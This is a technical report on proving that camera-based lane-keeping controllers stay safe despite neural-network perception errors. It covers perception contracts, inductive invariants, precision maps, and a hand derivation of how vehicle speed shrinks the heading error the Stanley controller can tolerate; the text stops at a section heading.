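# Certifying vision-based control systems: safety invariants under varying speed

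## How a camera steers a car, and what a safety proof must show

Vision-based control means steering a vehicle or robot using quantities that software extracts from camera images. In lane keeping, the most familiar case, a camera films the road ahead, a neural network picks out the lane markings, and a program computes how far to turn the wheels to keep the car between them. An engineer can analyse the steering program completely because it is only a few lines of arithmetic. But the network learned its behaviour from examples, and nobody can state in advance how far off its estimates will be in rain, in low sun or on worn paint.

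Certifying such a system means proving that the vehicle never enters a dangerous state even though the network makes errors. Control engineers have methods for proving this when a sensor has known error bounds, but neural networks don't come with such bounds. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign found a way to prove safety without them. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) replaces the network in the proof with a simple description of the errors it may make, and *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) develops this method into a general theory. Both papers analyse a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric car whose mathematical model is simple enough to work through by hand.

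### From image to steering angle

The car's computer works in rounds of a twentieth of a second. In each round the camera takes an image, the network and some supporting code reduce the image to two numbers, the controller turns those numbers into a steering angle, and the car rolls on to a new position, where the camera takes the next image. Hsieh and colleagues write the whole loop as one equation:

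x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

The state x(t) is the car's position and heading in round t, and the environment e is everything else that affects the image, such as light, road surface and the type of markings. The sensor function s maps the state and environment to an image. The perception function h maps the image to a percept, the low-dimensional estimate that the controller acts on. For lane keeping, the percept consists of the cross-track error d, which is the signed sideways distance between the car and the lane centre, and the heading error ψ, which is the angle between the lane's direction and the car's. The controller g maps the percept to a steering angle, and the dynamics f map the old state and the steering angle to the new state x(t+1).

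On the GEM, s covers the camera and some routine processing, including cropping the image, correcting lens distortion and scaling to 512 × 256 pixels. The network inside h is LaneNet, a published lane detector. It identifies the pixels that belong to lane markings and groups them into separate lines. Ordinary code then fits a polynomial to each line and converts the result to a view from above, which gives d and ψ.

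The controller never receives x(t) directly. An error in the percept changes the steering angle, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image. Average accuracy on a fixed collection of images is weak evidence of how the car will behave, because a few errors in the same direction can carry it to places where the network performs worse. Astorga and colleagues found in their data that when the car is near the edge of the road and points away from the lane, perception often fails and the controller steers the car off the road.

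### The car's equations

Three numbers make up the state: the position p along the road, the sideways position y and the heading θ, with the position measured at the centre of the front axle. The road is straight, the lane centre is the line y = 0, and positive y lies to the left. The kinematic bicycle model merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores tyre forces. It gives the next state as

p(t+1) = p(t) + v·cos(θ(t) + δ(t))·Δt

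y(t+1) = y(t) + v·sin(θ(t) + δ(t))·Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v/L)·sin(δ(t))·Δt

where v is the forward speed, Δt the length of one round, L the wheelbase and δ the steering angle, positive to the left. The ground truth, meaning the actual value of what the network estimates, is d = −y and ψ = −θ. A car to the left of the centre line thus has a negative d.

For g the Illinois group uses the Stanley controller, a steering law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2007:

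δ = ψ + arctan(K·d/v)

The term ψ turns the wheels parallel to the lane. The arctan term turns them further, towards the centre, by an angle that grows with the offset and shrinks with speed. The wheels cannot turn more than δmax in either direction, so the controller outputs δmax or −δmax whenever the formula gives an angle beyond that limit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | lane width | 4.0 m |
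| Δt | time step | 0.05 s |
| L | wheelbase | 1.75 m |
| K | controller gain | 0.45 |
| δmax | steering limit | 0.61 rad (35°) |
| v | forward speed | 2.5 to 3.0 m/s |

These values come from Astorga and colleagues. The 2021 preprint uses the same wheelbase, gain, steering limit and lane width, but a time step of 0.1 s and a single speed of 2.8 m/s.

Suppose that perception is perfect and that the car travels at 2.8 m/s, parallel to the centre line and 1.2 m to its left, so that y = 1.2 and θ = 0. Then d = −1.2, ψ = 0 and K·d/v = −0.193. The steering angle is arctan(−0.193) = −0.191 rad, or about 11° to the right, which is well inside the limit. In one round the car covers 0.14 m. Its sideways position changes by 0.14 × sin(−0.191) = −0.027 m, so y falls to about 1.173 m, and θ falls to about −0.015 rad as the car begins to turn towards the centre.

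The sideways motion depends on the sum θ + δ. When perception is perfect and the steering is within its limit, the heading cancels because ψ = −θ, and the sum reduces to arctan(K·d/v). The front axle therefore moves towards the centre line whichever way the car points. If the network overestimates ψ by e_ψ, the heading no longer cancels exactly, and the front axle's direction of motion is off by the full e_ψ.

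### Safety properties and invariants

A safety property is a condition on states that must hold at every moment. For the GEM, it is |d| ≤ W/2, meaning that the centre of the front axle stays within 2.0 m of the lane centre. The car can start from infinitely many positions and drive for any length of time, so a proof has to cover all possible runs, which even a million simulations without a violation cannot do.

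Proofs of this kind rely on an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves if it starts from a permitted state inside it. If every state in the invariant satisfies the safety property, the car is safe. It is hard to prove that a set is an invariant by following every run to its end. An inductive invariant is easier to check because it contains all the starting states, and every step from a state inside it ends inside it. Checking one step from each state in the set therefore covers runs of every length.

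An invariant can be true and still fail the one-step check. For example, a car with perfect perception never leaves the lane from sensible starting positions, but the condition |d| ≤ 2.0 m alone is not inductive. It also admits a car at y = 1.99 m that points 1.2 rad (69°) away from the lane. Even with the wheels at full lock to the right, that car moves out to about 2.07 m in the next round. No permitted run puts the car at that initial position and heading, but the check includes this state unless the invariant also restricts the heading.

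Astorga and colleagues restrict both quantities through an error function, a non-negative number that measures how far the car is from centred and aligned:

V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²)

The proof must show that V does not grow from one round to the next. The starting states have |d| ≤ 1.2 m and |ψ| ≤ 15° (0.262 rad), so V starts at 1.228 or less. If V never grows, |d| can never exceed 1.228 m, and the car cannot reach the lane boundary at 2.0 m. In the worked step, V fell from 1.200 to about 1.174.

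The function adds metres to radians, so an offset of 1 m counts as much as a misalignment of 57°. The property concerns a point on the front axle, not the car's full width. When that point is 1.228 m from the lane centre, it is 0.77 m from the boundary, so a car wider than about 1.54 m could already have a wheel over the line.

### Why nobody can specify "this image shows a lane"

Everything so far assumed correct percepts. We can't drop this assumption by verifying the network like other software, because we can't write down what it should output for each input, let alone prove that it does. Both steps are easy for the controller.

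An input to LaneNet consists of 512 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 393,216 numbers. Every such array is technically an image, as *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for verifying networks together with simulators, points out, but few of them make sense and no one can describe which. Defining objects in words does not help, because the words also have to be defined in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. One can write in formal logic that a pedestrian is something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but "leg" is then just as undefined. Similarly, a lane is the strip between two painted lines, but a painted line does not always look like a bright stripe, since it may lie in shadow next to sunlit asphalt or be half covered by snow. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds that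 people use networks because they suit problems that cannot be specified in detail. The training images convey the intended meaning, but only implicitly.

Verification tools need a formal statement to prove, so research on image networks has largely fallen back on local robustness, which can be stated without defining a lane. A network is locally robust at a given image if changing each pixel by at most a small number ε never alters the output, or never alters it by more than a set amount. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) described this shift early on.

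Tools for such proofs have become strong. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the field's annual contest, which includes a network with 138 million parameters and properties that perturb all 150,528 of its input values. But the perturbations are small. In the benchmark for vision transformers, a recent type of image network, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundred-thousandth of a metre, while the GEM at 2.8 m/s moves 14,000 times as far between two images.

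Larger values of ε would not close the gap, because robustness compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with the correct values. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) write in *Generate and Verify* that the property bounds how far small perturbations of fixed images can push the output, but gives no information about which kinds of images the network handles correctly. A network that outputs d = 0 and ψ = 0 for every image is robust for every ε, but the car it steers goes straight ahead and crosses the line when the road bends or the car is slightly misaligned. Allowing more kinds of image changes does not solve this problem. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) defined robustness to shifts and changes of lighting, which the pixel-by-pixel notion does not capture, but its guarantees are still local.

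A car can still be safe when the robustness proof for its network fails. An attacker can usually find some tiny change that fools a network, so strict pixel properties tend to fail. But the car is heavy and moves 14 cm per round, and one bad percept among many good ones shifts it by a few centimetres. Hsieh and colleagues cite this physical smoothness as a reason to analyse the whole control loop instead of the network alone.

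A robustness bound can still contribute to a safety proof if it shows that the estimation error stays within what the controller can tolerate. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) used a bound this way for a car that keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. An analysis of the controller showed that the car stays safe as long as the distance estimate is off by no more than 0.14. The network analysis bounded the error at 0.1298 across all inputs, not just one image, for pixel disturbances up to an assumed size. The safety conclusion depends on that assumption, which fog or glare may violate.

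### Perception contracts

A perception contract starts from that question. It is a rule M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of acceptable percepts. The contract makes no mention of pixels. It relates the ground truth to the estimate, two pairs of numbers in the case of the GEM, and it has to meet two conditions with respect to an invariant I and a range E of environments:

- **Conformance:** for every state x in I and every environment e in E, the network's actual percept h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
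- **Preservation:** for every state x in I and every percept z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in I.

Hsieh and colleagues stated both conditions in 2021, when they still called M an abstraction of the perception system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) keeps both conditions but calls preservation "correctness". The range E corresponds to what the car industry calls the operational design domain, the road, light, weather and speed conditions in which a manufacturer claims the system is safe.

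Together the conditions imply safety, by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose that every state in I is safe and that the car starts in I. If the car is still in I after t rounds, then by conformance the percept the network produces belongs to M(x(t)). By preservation, every percept in that set leads to a next state in I, so the car is still in I after t + 1 rounds. The car therefore stays in I in every round. The environment may change along the way, for instance from day to dusk, as long as it stays within E.

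The argument also needs a premise about f. Because the argument is about the bicycle model rather than the real car, Astorga and colleagues require that the model simulate the real environment, meaning that for every move the real car can make, the model must contain a matching move with the same ground truth. A model may satisfy this by allowing several outcomes for one steering command, for example to cover a skid. The bicycle equations above allow only one outcome per command.

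For the earlier example of a car at y = 1.2 m and θ = 0, travelling at 2.8 m/s, the equations show that preservation holds, meaning V does not grow, as long as δ is zero or negative and the car does not steer left. If the network gets the offset right, it can overestimate ψ by up to 0.19 rad (11°) without V growing. If it gets the heading right, it can misplace the car by up to 1.2 m towards the centre line. Errors in the other direction make the car turn right more sharply, which does not increase V in this round. A single symmetric error bar would describe these limits badly, but a contract can let the permitted error vary with the state.

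If the car is 1 cm to the left of the centre line, an estimate that is 2 cm off may place it on the right. The controller then steers left and V grows. No real network is accurate enough to rule this out, although a car so close to the centre is in no danger. An invariant that is too strict can therefore make a contract impossible for a safe system, so Astorga and colleagues relax it to let V grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ. With ρ = 1.0, the limit of 1.228 m on the offset still holds.

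Preservation involves only M, the steering law, the equations of motion and the invariant I, all of which are explicit formulas in a few variables. A constraint solver can therefore search for a counterexample, which would be a state x in I and a percept in M(x) from which the car leaves I. If the solver proves that none exists, preservation is proved for the model.

Conformance involves s, the function from the world to the image, and nobody has a formula for s. Such a formula would have to give the exact picture that the camera takes for every position of the car and every kind of weather, dirt and road paint. Hsieh and colleagues write that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about s, and Astorga and colleagues hold that conformance cannot be formally proved. In Miao and colleagues' account, too, evidence for conformance comes from data. Engineers collect images for which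 they know the ground truth, from a simulator or from a car with additional position sensors, run the network on them and count how often the percept falls inside M(x). A contract thus serves both as a means of proof and as a test specification for the network, as *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) stresses in its study of aircraft and drones.

Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but preservation harder. If M(x) contains every possible percept, any network conforms, but preservation fails because some of those percepts would make the controller steer the car out of the lane. If M(x) contains only the ground truth, preservation holds as long as the car is safe under perfect perception, but no real network conforms. A useful contract has to be wide where the network's estimates scatter and narrow where an error would be unsafe. The Illinois group computes such contracts from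 labelled images.

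## Bounding a vision network's error at one fixed speed

The first contracts for the GEM come from a November 2021 preprint by Hsieh and colleagues and its extended journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, which Hsieh, Li and colleagues published in 2022. In both, the simulated car travels at a constant 2.8 m/s (about 10 km/h) and each round lasts 0.1 s, so the car moves 0.28 m between images.

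The two versions use the same method but make different claims. In the preprint, the group calls its contract an "abstraction" of the perception system, which by the group's own definition must cover every output of the network. In the journal version, the group calls it an "approximate abstraction", because nobody can show that it covers every output. The journal version also adds a statistical margin, computing times, simulated drives and a weaker invariant, and it puts a different error function first.

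### From a grid of states to a contract

The contract covers cars up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and heading up to 15° away from the lane's direction. Three grids divide these states into cells. Each grid has eight strips for sideways position, each 0.3 m wide, and 5, 10 or 20 strips for heading, which makes 40, 80 or 160 cells. Position along the road does not matter because the road is straight.

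For each cell, the Gazebo robotics simulator renders images from randomly chosen states, so the ground truth z\* = (d, ψ) is known exactly. LaneNet turns each image into a percept, and linear regression finds the matrix A and vector b that bring A·z\* + b closest to those percepts. The result describes the network's average output in that cell, including its bias. Because of this bias, which varies from cell to cell, a contract centred on the ground truth would reject many ordinary percepts that err in the direction of the bias.

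The contract accepts every percept within a radius r of the fitted centre:

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A·z\* + b)‖ ≤ r }

The images determine the centre, but the radius comes from the safety requirement: it should be as large as possible without taking in any percept that makes the error function V grow. For each cell the group therefore solves an optimisation problem:

r\* = minimum of ‖z − (A·z\* + b)‖ over all states x in the cell and all percepts z for which V(next state) > V(x)

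Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches the whole cell for the harmful percept closest to the fitted centre, with the steering law and the bicycle equations as constraints. It returns an estimate of the minimum distance and a bound on the estimate's error. Subtracting the bound from the estimate gives a radius r that is safely below r\*. If the cell contains no harmful percept, r is infinite and the contract accepts any percept.

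In the earlier example, the car is 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and parallel to it, with V = √(d² + ψ²). If LaneNet is right on average, the ball is centred on the true percept (−1.2, 0), and the nearest harmful percept is about 0.19 away, almost entirely in heading. A ball of this radius also limits the offset error to 0.19 m, although the car could tolerate 1.2 m towards the centre line. The ball excludes most of these tolerable errors because it treats a metre and a radian as equal. The method also works with other norms and rescaled coordinates, which would stretch the ball. Later learned contracts do not use a ball.

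One radius must apply to every state in a cell, so the worst state determines it. If the cells are smaller, fewer states share a cell with the worst one, and the other cells can have larger radii. A straight-line fit also follows the network more closely over a smaller range. The computation time is modest, at about seven seconds per cell, or 271 seconds for the 40-cell grid and 1,097 seconds for the 160-cell grid.

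Each cell needs seven numbers: four for A, two for b and one for r. The finest contract therefore consists of 1,120 numbers plus the grid. It replaces a network that has more than three million neurons, according to Hsieh's doctoral dissertation, *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The group wanted a description that engineers could read to see where and in which direction the network errs.

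### Checking the program as well as the formulas

The code a car runs can differ from the formula it implements. The C version of the steering law, for example, computes arctan(K·d/v) with a library function that avoids dividing by zero. The group therefore writes the contract in C too. A precondition requires the state to lie in one of the cells, a variable z may take any value, and a postcondition restricts z to the ball for that cell. CBMC, a tool that searches for inputs on which a C program violates a stated condition, then analyses the contract together with the code for the steering law and the bicycle model. It confirms that V does not grow under any of the contracts.

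This is a second proof of preservation, independent of Gurobi, but CBMC checks only one step from each state in the grid. For an inductive proof, that step must also end in a state that the contract covers, and a non-increasing V doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a car 1 m to the left of the centre line points 15° to the right, and the network underestimates ψ by 0.15 rad. For a network that is right on average, the radius in this cell is about 0.17, so the contract accepts the percept. The car turns slightly further to the right and V falls from 1.034 to 0.954. The car now points 15.4° to the right, which is outside the grid, so the contract does not cover its state. The car is in no danger, because it is heading back to the centre, but the induction stops there. Closing the gap would require more cells or a separate proof that the heading stays within 15°.

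### Three error functions

Requiring that V never grows replaces an explicit invariant because, as Hsieh explains, it makes the set of states with V ≤ c an invariant for every threshold c. This is more than safety needs, since a single invariant that contains the starting states and lies within the lane would be enough. How restrictive this is depends on the choice of V, and the group tried three functions.

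| Error function | States where it is zero | Where no useful bound exists |
|---|---|---|
| V1 = \|ψ + arctan(K·d/v)\| | For each offset, the one heading at which the wheels are straight | A diagonal band through the centre of the map |
| V2 = \|d\| | Every state on the centre line, whatever the heading | A band along the line d = 0 |
| V3 = √(d² + ψ²) | Only the centred and aligned state | A patch around that state |

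The preprint uses V1 for its main results and presents V2 and V3 as variations. The journal version uses V3, the function from the worked example, for its main results and covers V1 and V2 in its appendix.

V1 is the size of the steering angle that the Stanley controller would command under perfect perception. For a car 1.2 m to the left of the centre line, V1 is zero when the car points 0.191 rad (11°) to the right, because the wheels are then straight and the car is rolling towards the centre. We can call this the matching heading. One round later, the car is 1.147 m from the centre line and the matching heading has fallen to 0.182 rad, so V1 has risen to about 0.008 even though the percept was perfect. The same happens wherever the car points back towards the centre at the matching heading, so any ball that contains the true percept breaks the requirement in those states.

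V1 can also be zero when the car is outside the lane. For example, a car 2.5 m from the lane centre has V1 = 0 if it points back at 22°. Even a proof that V1 never grows would therefore need a further condition to show that the car stays in its lane. The preprint describes the V1 requirement as too weak to prove in one step and recommends looking for a stronger inductive invariant.

V2 does better under perfect perception, which reduces the offset by about 4.5% per round. The difficulty arises on the centre line, where V2 is zero and any sideways movement increases it. The car avoids sideways movement only if the steering angle cancels the heading exactly. This applies at every heading, so the band follows the whole line d = 0.

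V3 is zero in a single state, so only a patch around that state lacks a useful bound. V3 is the best of the three for this car because it leaves the fewest states without a useful bound and limits both the offset and the heading.

### Precision maps

Preservation holds by construction, so the group only has to test conformance, which it does cell by cell. The contract's precision in a cell is the fraction of LaneNet's test percepts there that fall inside the ball. The images show straight roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The preprint and the journal version both report at least 300 images per cell, or 48,000 for the finest grid, but the preprint gives this figure for the regression data and the journal version gives it for the test data.

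The group plots the results as maps, with one coloured square per cell. Precision rises as the cells get smaller, and several cells in the finest grid exceed 90%. Precision also rises when the test includes only two-lane roads, because LaneNet's percepts scatter less when the surroundings vary less. The journal version reports the same pattern for 32 regions bounded by lines of equal V instead of the rectangular grid.

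With V3, precision is close to zero around the lane centre and low in two corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre and heading further away. The corners matter more for safety. At the extreme corner, 1.2 m out and 15° off, a perfect percept would reduce V from 1.228 to 1.163 in one round, so the steering law can tolerate some perception error. Precision is low there because LaneNet's estimates are poor, which is consistent with the perception failures Astorga and colleagues later found near the edge of the road.

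Three hundred images give only an estimate of the true precision. Hsieh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured frequency can be from the true probability:

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln β / 2N)

Here p̂ is the measured precision, p the true precision, N the number of images and 1 − β the confidence level. For N = 300 and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062, so a cell with a measured precision of 90% has a true precision of at least about 84%. That confidence applies to each cell separately. Being 90% confident about all 160 cells together would require widening the margin to about 0.11.

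### Why the bound collapses at the lane centre

If the offset estimate is correct and the car is parallel to the lane at a distance y from the centre line, the largest overestimate of ψ that does not increase V3 is arctan(K·y/v). At 2.8 m/s, this limit falls from 11° at 1.2 m to 2.8° at 0.3 m, 0.09° at 1 cm and zero at the centre. The worst state in a cell determines the radius of the whole cell, so any cell that contains or touches the centre has a radius of zero, however accurate the network is.

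The result is often worse than a tiny ball. If LaneNet's average percept is slightly biased, the centre of the ball is itself a harmful percept, so no percept satisfies the contract and the precision is zero by definition. A finer grid makes the patch smaller but cannot remove it. Hsieh and colleagues compare this to steering with an instrument of limited resolution, where feedback can hold a system near its target but can't bring it exactly to rest there.

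This does not mean that the car is in danger. Even if a nonsensical percept turned the wheels to full lock, a centred and aligned car would move only 0.16 m sideways in one round, and the lane boundary is 2.0 m away. The car would then be in a state with a larger tolerance in the next round.

The patch is still a serious gap in the proof, because a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, where the contract accepts almost none of the network's percepts. The journal version therefore also tries the relaxed invariant V3 ≤ ρ. The bound ρ must be at least 1.228 to contain all the starting states and less than 2.0 to exclude everything outside the lane. The journal version uses 1.27, which removes the white patch at the centre but leaves the two white corners.

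From any state within 0.9 m of the centre line and 15° of the lane's direction, even full lock in the wrong direction leaves V at 1.17 or less after one round. No single percept can break the invariant from there, so the contract may accept all of them, and the improvement at the centre gives no information about LaneNet. The safety argument then depends entirely on the outer strips, which include the corners where LaneNet performs badly. The set V3 ≤ 1.27 also contains headings of up to 73°, for which the study has no images.

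### A robot between crop rows

The group repeated the analysis on a simulated farm robot that drives between rows of plants. Its vision system, CropFollow, uses ResNet-18, a general-purpose image network, to estimate the robot's offset and heading relative to the midline between the rows. The robot travels at 1.0 m/s and steers by commanding a turning rate. It must stay within 0.38 m of the midline to avoid hitting the plants, and within 30° of the row's direction because the network becomes highly inaccurate beyond that angle. The images show five kinds of field: corn at three growth stages and tobacco at two.

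With V1 as the error function and grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, the maps look much like the car's. A white band crosses the middle, two corners are white, and smaller cells score higher. The pattern therefore does not depend on LaneNet or the bicycle model. But both systems use a form of the Stanley controller and the same two-number percept, an offset and an angle, so the test provides little evidence about vehicles that need more than those two numbers.

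The robot's safety limit, the distance at which it hits the corn, is 0.228 m in the preprint and 0.38 m in the journal version, which uses 0.228 m only as the edge of the grid. In both versions, the formula defines a state as unsafe only if the offset and the heading both exceed their limits, so driving straight into the plants would count as safe. Hsieh corrects the formula in the dissertation.

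### Precision is not a probability of safety

The safety proof assumes that every percept satisfies the contract. At 90% precision and ten rounds per second, about one percept per second would violate it. If errors in successive rounds were independent, the car would have a 4% chance of driving for three seconds without a violation. The measurements do not support Hsieh and colleagues' claim that the system is safe in the parts of the map where precision exceeds 90%, which they base on the contract probably covering the network's outputs there. Miao and colleagues likewise write that such contracts can rigorously prove that a car stays in its lane, but this is true only if the network conforms to them.

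A violation means only that V may rise in one round, and the next percept may well correct it. Turning precision into a probability of leaving the lane would require knowing how large the violations are, how often they follow one another and which states the car visits. The test measures none of these because it draws states and surroundings uniformly and treats each image separately. On a real drive, consecutive images are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes an error in one round will probably cause another in the next. Both versions warn against reading precision as a probability of system-level safety. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem by combining the error model, the safety guarantee and a check against the deployment environment.

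The journal version does test the whole loop. In 50 simulated drives of three seconds each, the group replaced LaneNet with percepts drawn at random from the coarsest contract, and compared these with drives from the same starting positions under LaneNet and under perfect perception. On average, the true value of V was nearly the same with the contract as with LaneNet. This is evidence that the contract matches the network's typical behaviour, but safety depends on unusual percepts, which barely affect an average. All the drives also began 0.6 to 0.9 m from the centre and within 3° of the lane's direction, well away from the bad corners.

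A car could not check the contract directly while driving, because it does not have the ground truth. Hsieh suggests using a second source, such as GPS, as a noisy substitute, but leaves open how to allow for the noise.

The conditions are also narrow. *Refining Perception Contracts* points out that the early contracts covered fixed ranges of environments and relatively simple applications. Every road in the study is straight. On a bend, the lane's direction changes as the car moves, so ψ no longer equals −θ and the equations behind every radius change. Speed is also constant. It appears in the steering law, the equations of motion and V1, so a radius that Gurobi computes for 2.8 m/s is not guaranteed to hold at 2.5 or 3.0 m/s.

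## How forward speed changes the perception error a car can tolerate

This section derives by hand, from the bicycle model and the Stanley law, how forward speed changes the tolerable perception error. The derivation uses the Illinois group's published equations and constants, but the calculations and results are this report's own. The time step is 0.05 s unless stated otherwise.

### The tolerance formula

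Suppose the network estimates the offset as d + e_d and the heading error as ψ + e_ψ. Since d = −y and ψ = −θ, the Stanley law gives

δ = −θ + e_ψ + arctan(K(e_d − y)/v)

as long as the wheels stay short of their limit. The front axle moves in the direction θ + δ, so the heading θ cancels. The sideways position in the next round is

y' = y + v·Δt·sin(e_ψ + arctan(K(e_d − y)/v))

Now take the band |y| ≤ c and put the car on its left edge, at y = c. The car stays in the band if the sine is zero or negative, which means

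e_ψ ≤ arctan(K(c − e_d)/v)

The right edge gives the same condition with the signs reversed. Cars that start further in are less critical. With the same errors, moving the starting point outwards by 1 cm moves the end point outwards by 0.98 to 1 cm, so a car that starts inside the band cannot end up further out than one that starts on the edge.

One case remains: a car that points steeply away from the lane needs more steering than the wheels can give. Adding a heading limit of 35°, equal to the steering limit, to the invariant excludes this case. A car at 35° or less with its wheels at full lock towards the centre moves parallel to the lane or inwards. In each 0.05 s round, the heading also turns part of the way towards the steering law's target direction, and it doesn't overshoot as long as the car travels no more than one wheelbase per round, which holds up to 35 m/s. The rectangle |y|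 ≤ 1.2 m, |θ| ≤ 35° is therefore an inductive invariant of the model at any speed from 1.8 to 35 m/s, provided that |e_ψ| ≤ arctan(K(c − |e_d|)/v) in every round.

| Forward speed | Heading tolerance, offset exact | Heading tolerance, car placed 0.3 m too near the centre | Offset margin lost per degree of heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 12.2° | 9.2° | 0.10 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 10.9° | 8.2° | 0.11 m |
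| 3.0 m/s | 10.2° | 7.7° | 0.12 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.1° | 2.3° | 0.39 m |
| 30 m/s | 1.0° | 0.8° | 1.16 m |

The values are for c = 1.2 m, and they fall almost exactly as 1/v because of how the Stanley law works. The law divides by v, so the car returns to the centre at a sideways speed of about K·y whatever its forward speed. An appendix by Hsieh and colleagues gives the exact expression, K·d/√(1 + (K·d/v)²), in a proof that follows Hoffmann's original one. At 1.2 m this is 0.53 m/s at very low speed and 0.54 m/s at motorway speed. A heading error pushes the car sideways at about v·e_ψ, which grows with speed. The tolerance is the error at which this push equals the fixed return speed, so a car going ten times as fast can tolerate a tenth of the error.

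If the heading estimate is exact, the network can misplace the car by up to 1.2 m towards the centre line at any speed. A heading error uses up more of this margin as speed increases. A one-degree error uses up 11 cm at 2.8 m/s and nearly the whole margin at 30 m/s. A contract for a fast car should therefore limit heading errors much more strictly than offset errors.

### If the controller's speed reading is wrong

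The derivation used the same v for the speed reading in the Stanley law and the car's true speed in the equations of motion. If the two differ, the tolerance depends only on the reading, because the true speed multiplies the sine and cannot change its sign. A car that travels at 2.8 m/s with a speedometer showing 3.0 m/s has a tolerance of 10.2° instead of 10.9°. Overestimating the speed is therefore the unsafe error for this invariant, because it lowers the tolerance.

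A speed reading that is too low increases the tolerance in the model but makes the car steer more sharply. In an extreme case, the reading sticks at 2.8 m/s while the car accelerates to 30 m/s. From 1.2 m out, the control law then sends the car back towards the centre at 5.7 m/s sideways, or 28 cm per round. The car still stays within the band in the model, but passengers would not consider this safe. Deliberately raising K with speed would have the same effect, since only the ratio K/v matters. To keep a tolerance of 10.9° at 30 m/s, K would have to be 4.8 instead of 0.45, and every small error in the offset would produce a swerve.

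### A state dominated by heading error

The band measures only the offset. The error function V3 = √(d² + ψ²) also counts the heading, and its tolerance depends on which of the two dominates. For a car 1.2 m out and parallel to the lane, the limit on overestimating ψ is the same as in the table. But for a car on the centre line that points 15° to the left, the tolerance falls much more slowly:

| Forward speed | Largest e_ψ for which V3 does not grow |
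|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 13.7° |
| 2.8 m/s | 13.5° |
| 3.0 m/s | 13.4° |
| 10 m/s | 11.2° |
| 30 m/s | 8.0° |

In this state, a network that overestimates ψ by 13.5° outputs a heading of only 1.5° to the left. The wheels then turn slightly to the right and the heading improves a little. Meanwhile the car moves away from the centre line, but this adds little to V3 at first because V3 is a sum of squares. An offset of 3 cm adds only 0.0009 to a total of about 0.07. Higher speed increases both the turn and the sideways movement, and their effects on V3 partly cancel.

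At 30 m/s, there is also a limit on how far the network can underestimate ψ. Beyond about 9.4°, the car turns so hard that it crosses the line and V3 grows. At 2.8 m/s, no underestimate has this effect, because even full lock to the right lowers V3.

No single factor therefore converts a contract for one speed into a contract for another. Dividing every permitted error by the same number would be correct at the edge of the band but needlessly strict near the centre line, so a solver has to redo the calculation for each region of states.

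### When speed changes during the drive

So far the car has kept a constant speed. Whether a proof survives braking and acceleration depends on whether speed appears in the invariant.

Some invariants, such as the rectangle above or a bound on V3, do not contain speed. Suppose a solver proves that from any state in such an invariant set, at any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, every acceptable percept leads to a state in the set after one round. The proof for each round depends only on the speed in that round, so it still applies if the car has a different speed within the range in the next one. By induction, a car that starts in the set stays there for every sequence of speeds in the range, however abrupt the changes. The accelerator and brakes only need to be proven to keep the speed within the range.

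Speed also changes during a round, after the controller has read it. The reading then differs slightly from the average speed over the round, as it would with an inaccurate speedometer, so the range in the proof has to allow for this difference.

A solver has to treat v as an unknown that can take any value in the range. Checking only the highest speed, where the tolerance is smallest, works for the rectangle as long as the offset error stays below 1.2 m, but it fails for contracts that let one error compensate for another. Suppose a car on the left edge of the band gets a percept with an offset error of 1.5 m, which places it to the right of the centre line, and a heading error of −2°, which steers it to the right. At 10 m/s the offset error steers the car 0.8° to the left, but the heading error has the larger effect, so the car moves inwards. At 2.8 m/s the same offset error steers it 2.8°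 to the left, and the car leaves the band.

V1 = |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)| depends on speed, so the argument breaks down when speed varies. In the earlier worked step with perfect perception, the car started 1.2 m left of the centre line, parallel to it, at 2.8 m/s. It ended the step 1.1735 m left of the line, pointing 0.0151 rad to the right. If the speed stays the same, V1 falls from 0.1905 to about 0.171. But if the driver brakes so that the next step starts at less than 2.531 m/s, the arctan term rises above 0.2057 and V1 exceeds its old value. This requires losing more than 0.269 m/s in 0.05 s, a deceleration of more than 5.4 m/s². With the preprint's time step of 0.1 s, the threshold is 5.0 m/s².

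A deceleration of 5.4 m/s² is hard braking, about what a driver does in an emergency. The car is now closer to the lane centre, pointing towards it and moving more slowly. V1 rises only because the steering law requires a larger angle at lower speed, but an inductive proof based on V1 would still fail here.

A bound on V1 does not ensure that the car stays in its lane, even at constant speed. Acceleration weakens the bound further because it lowers V1 without improving the car's position. For a car parallel to the lane, V1 = 0.1905 corresponds to an offset of 1.2 m at 2.8 m/s and 4.3 m at 10 m/s.

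### Three ways to cover a range of speeds

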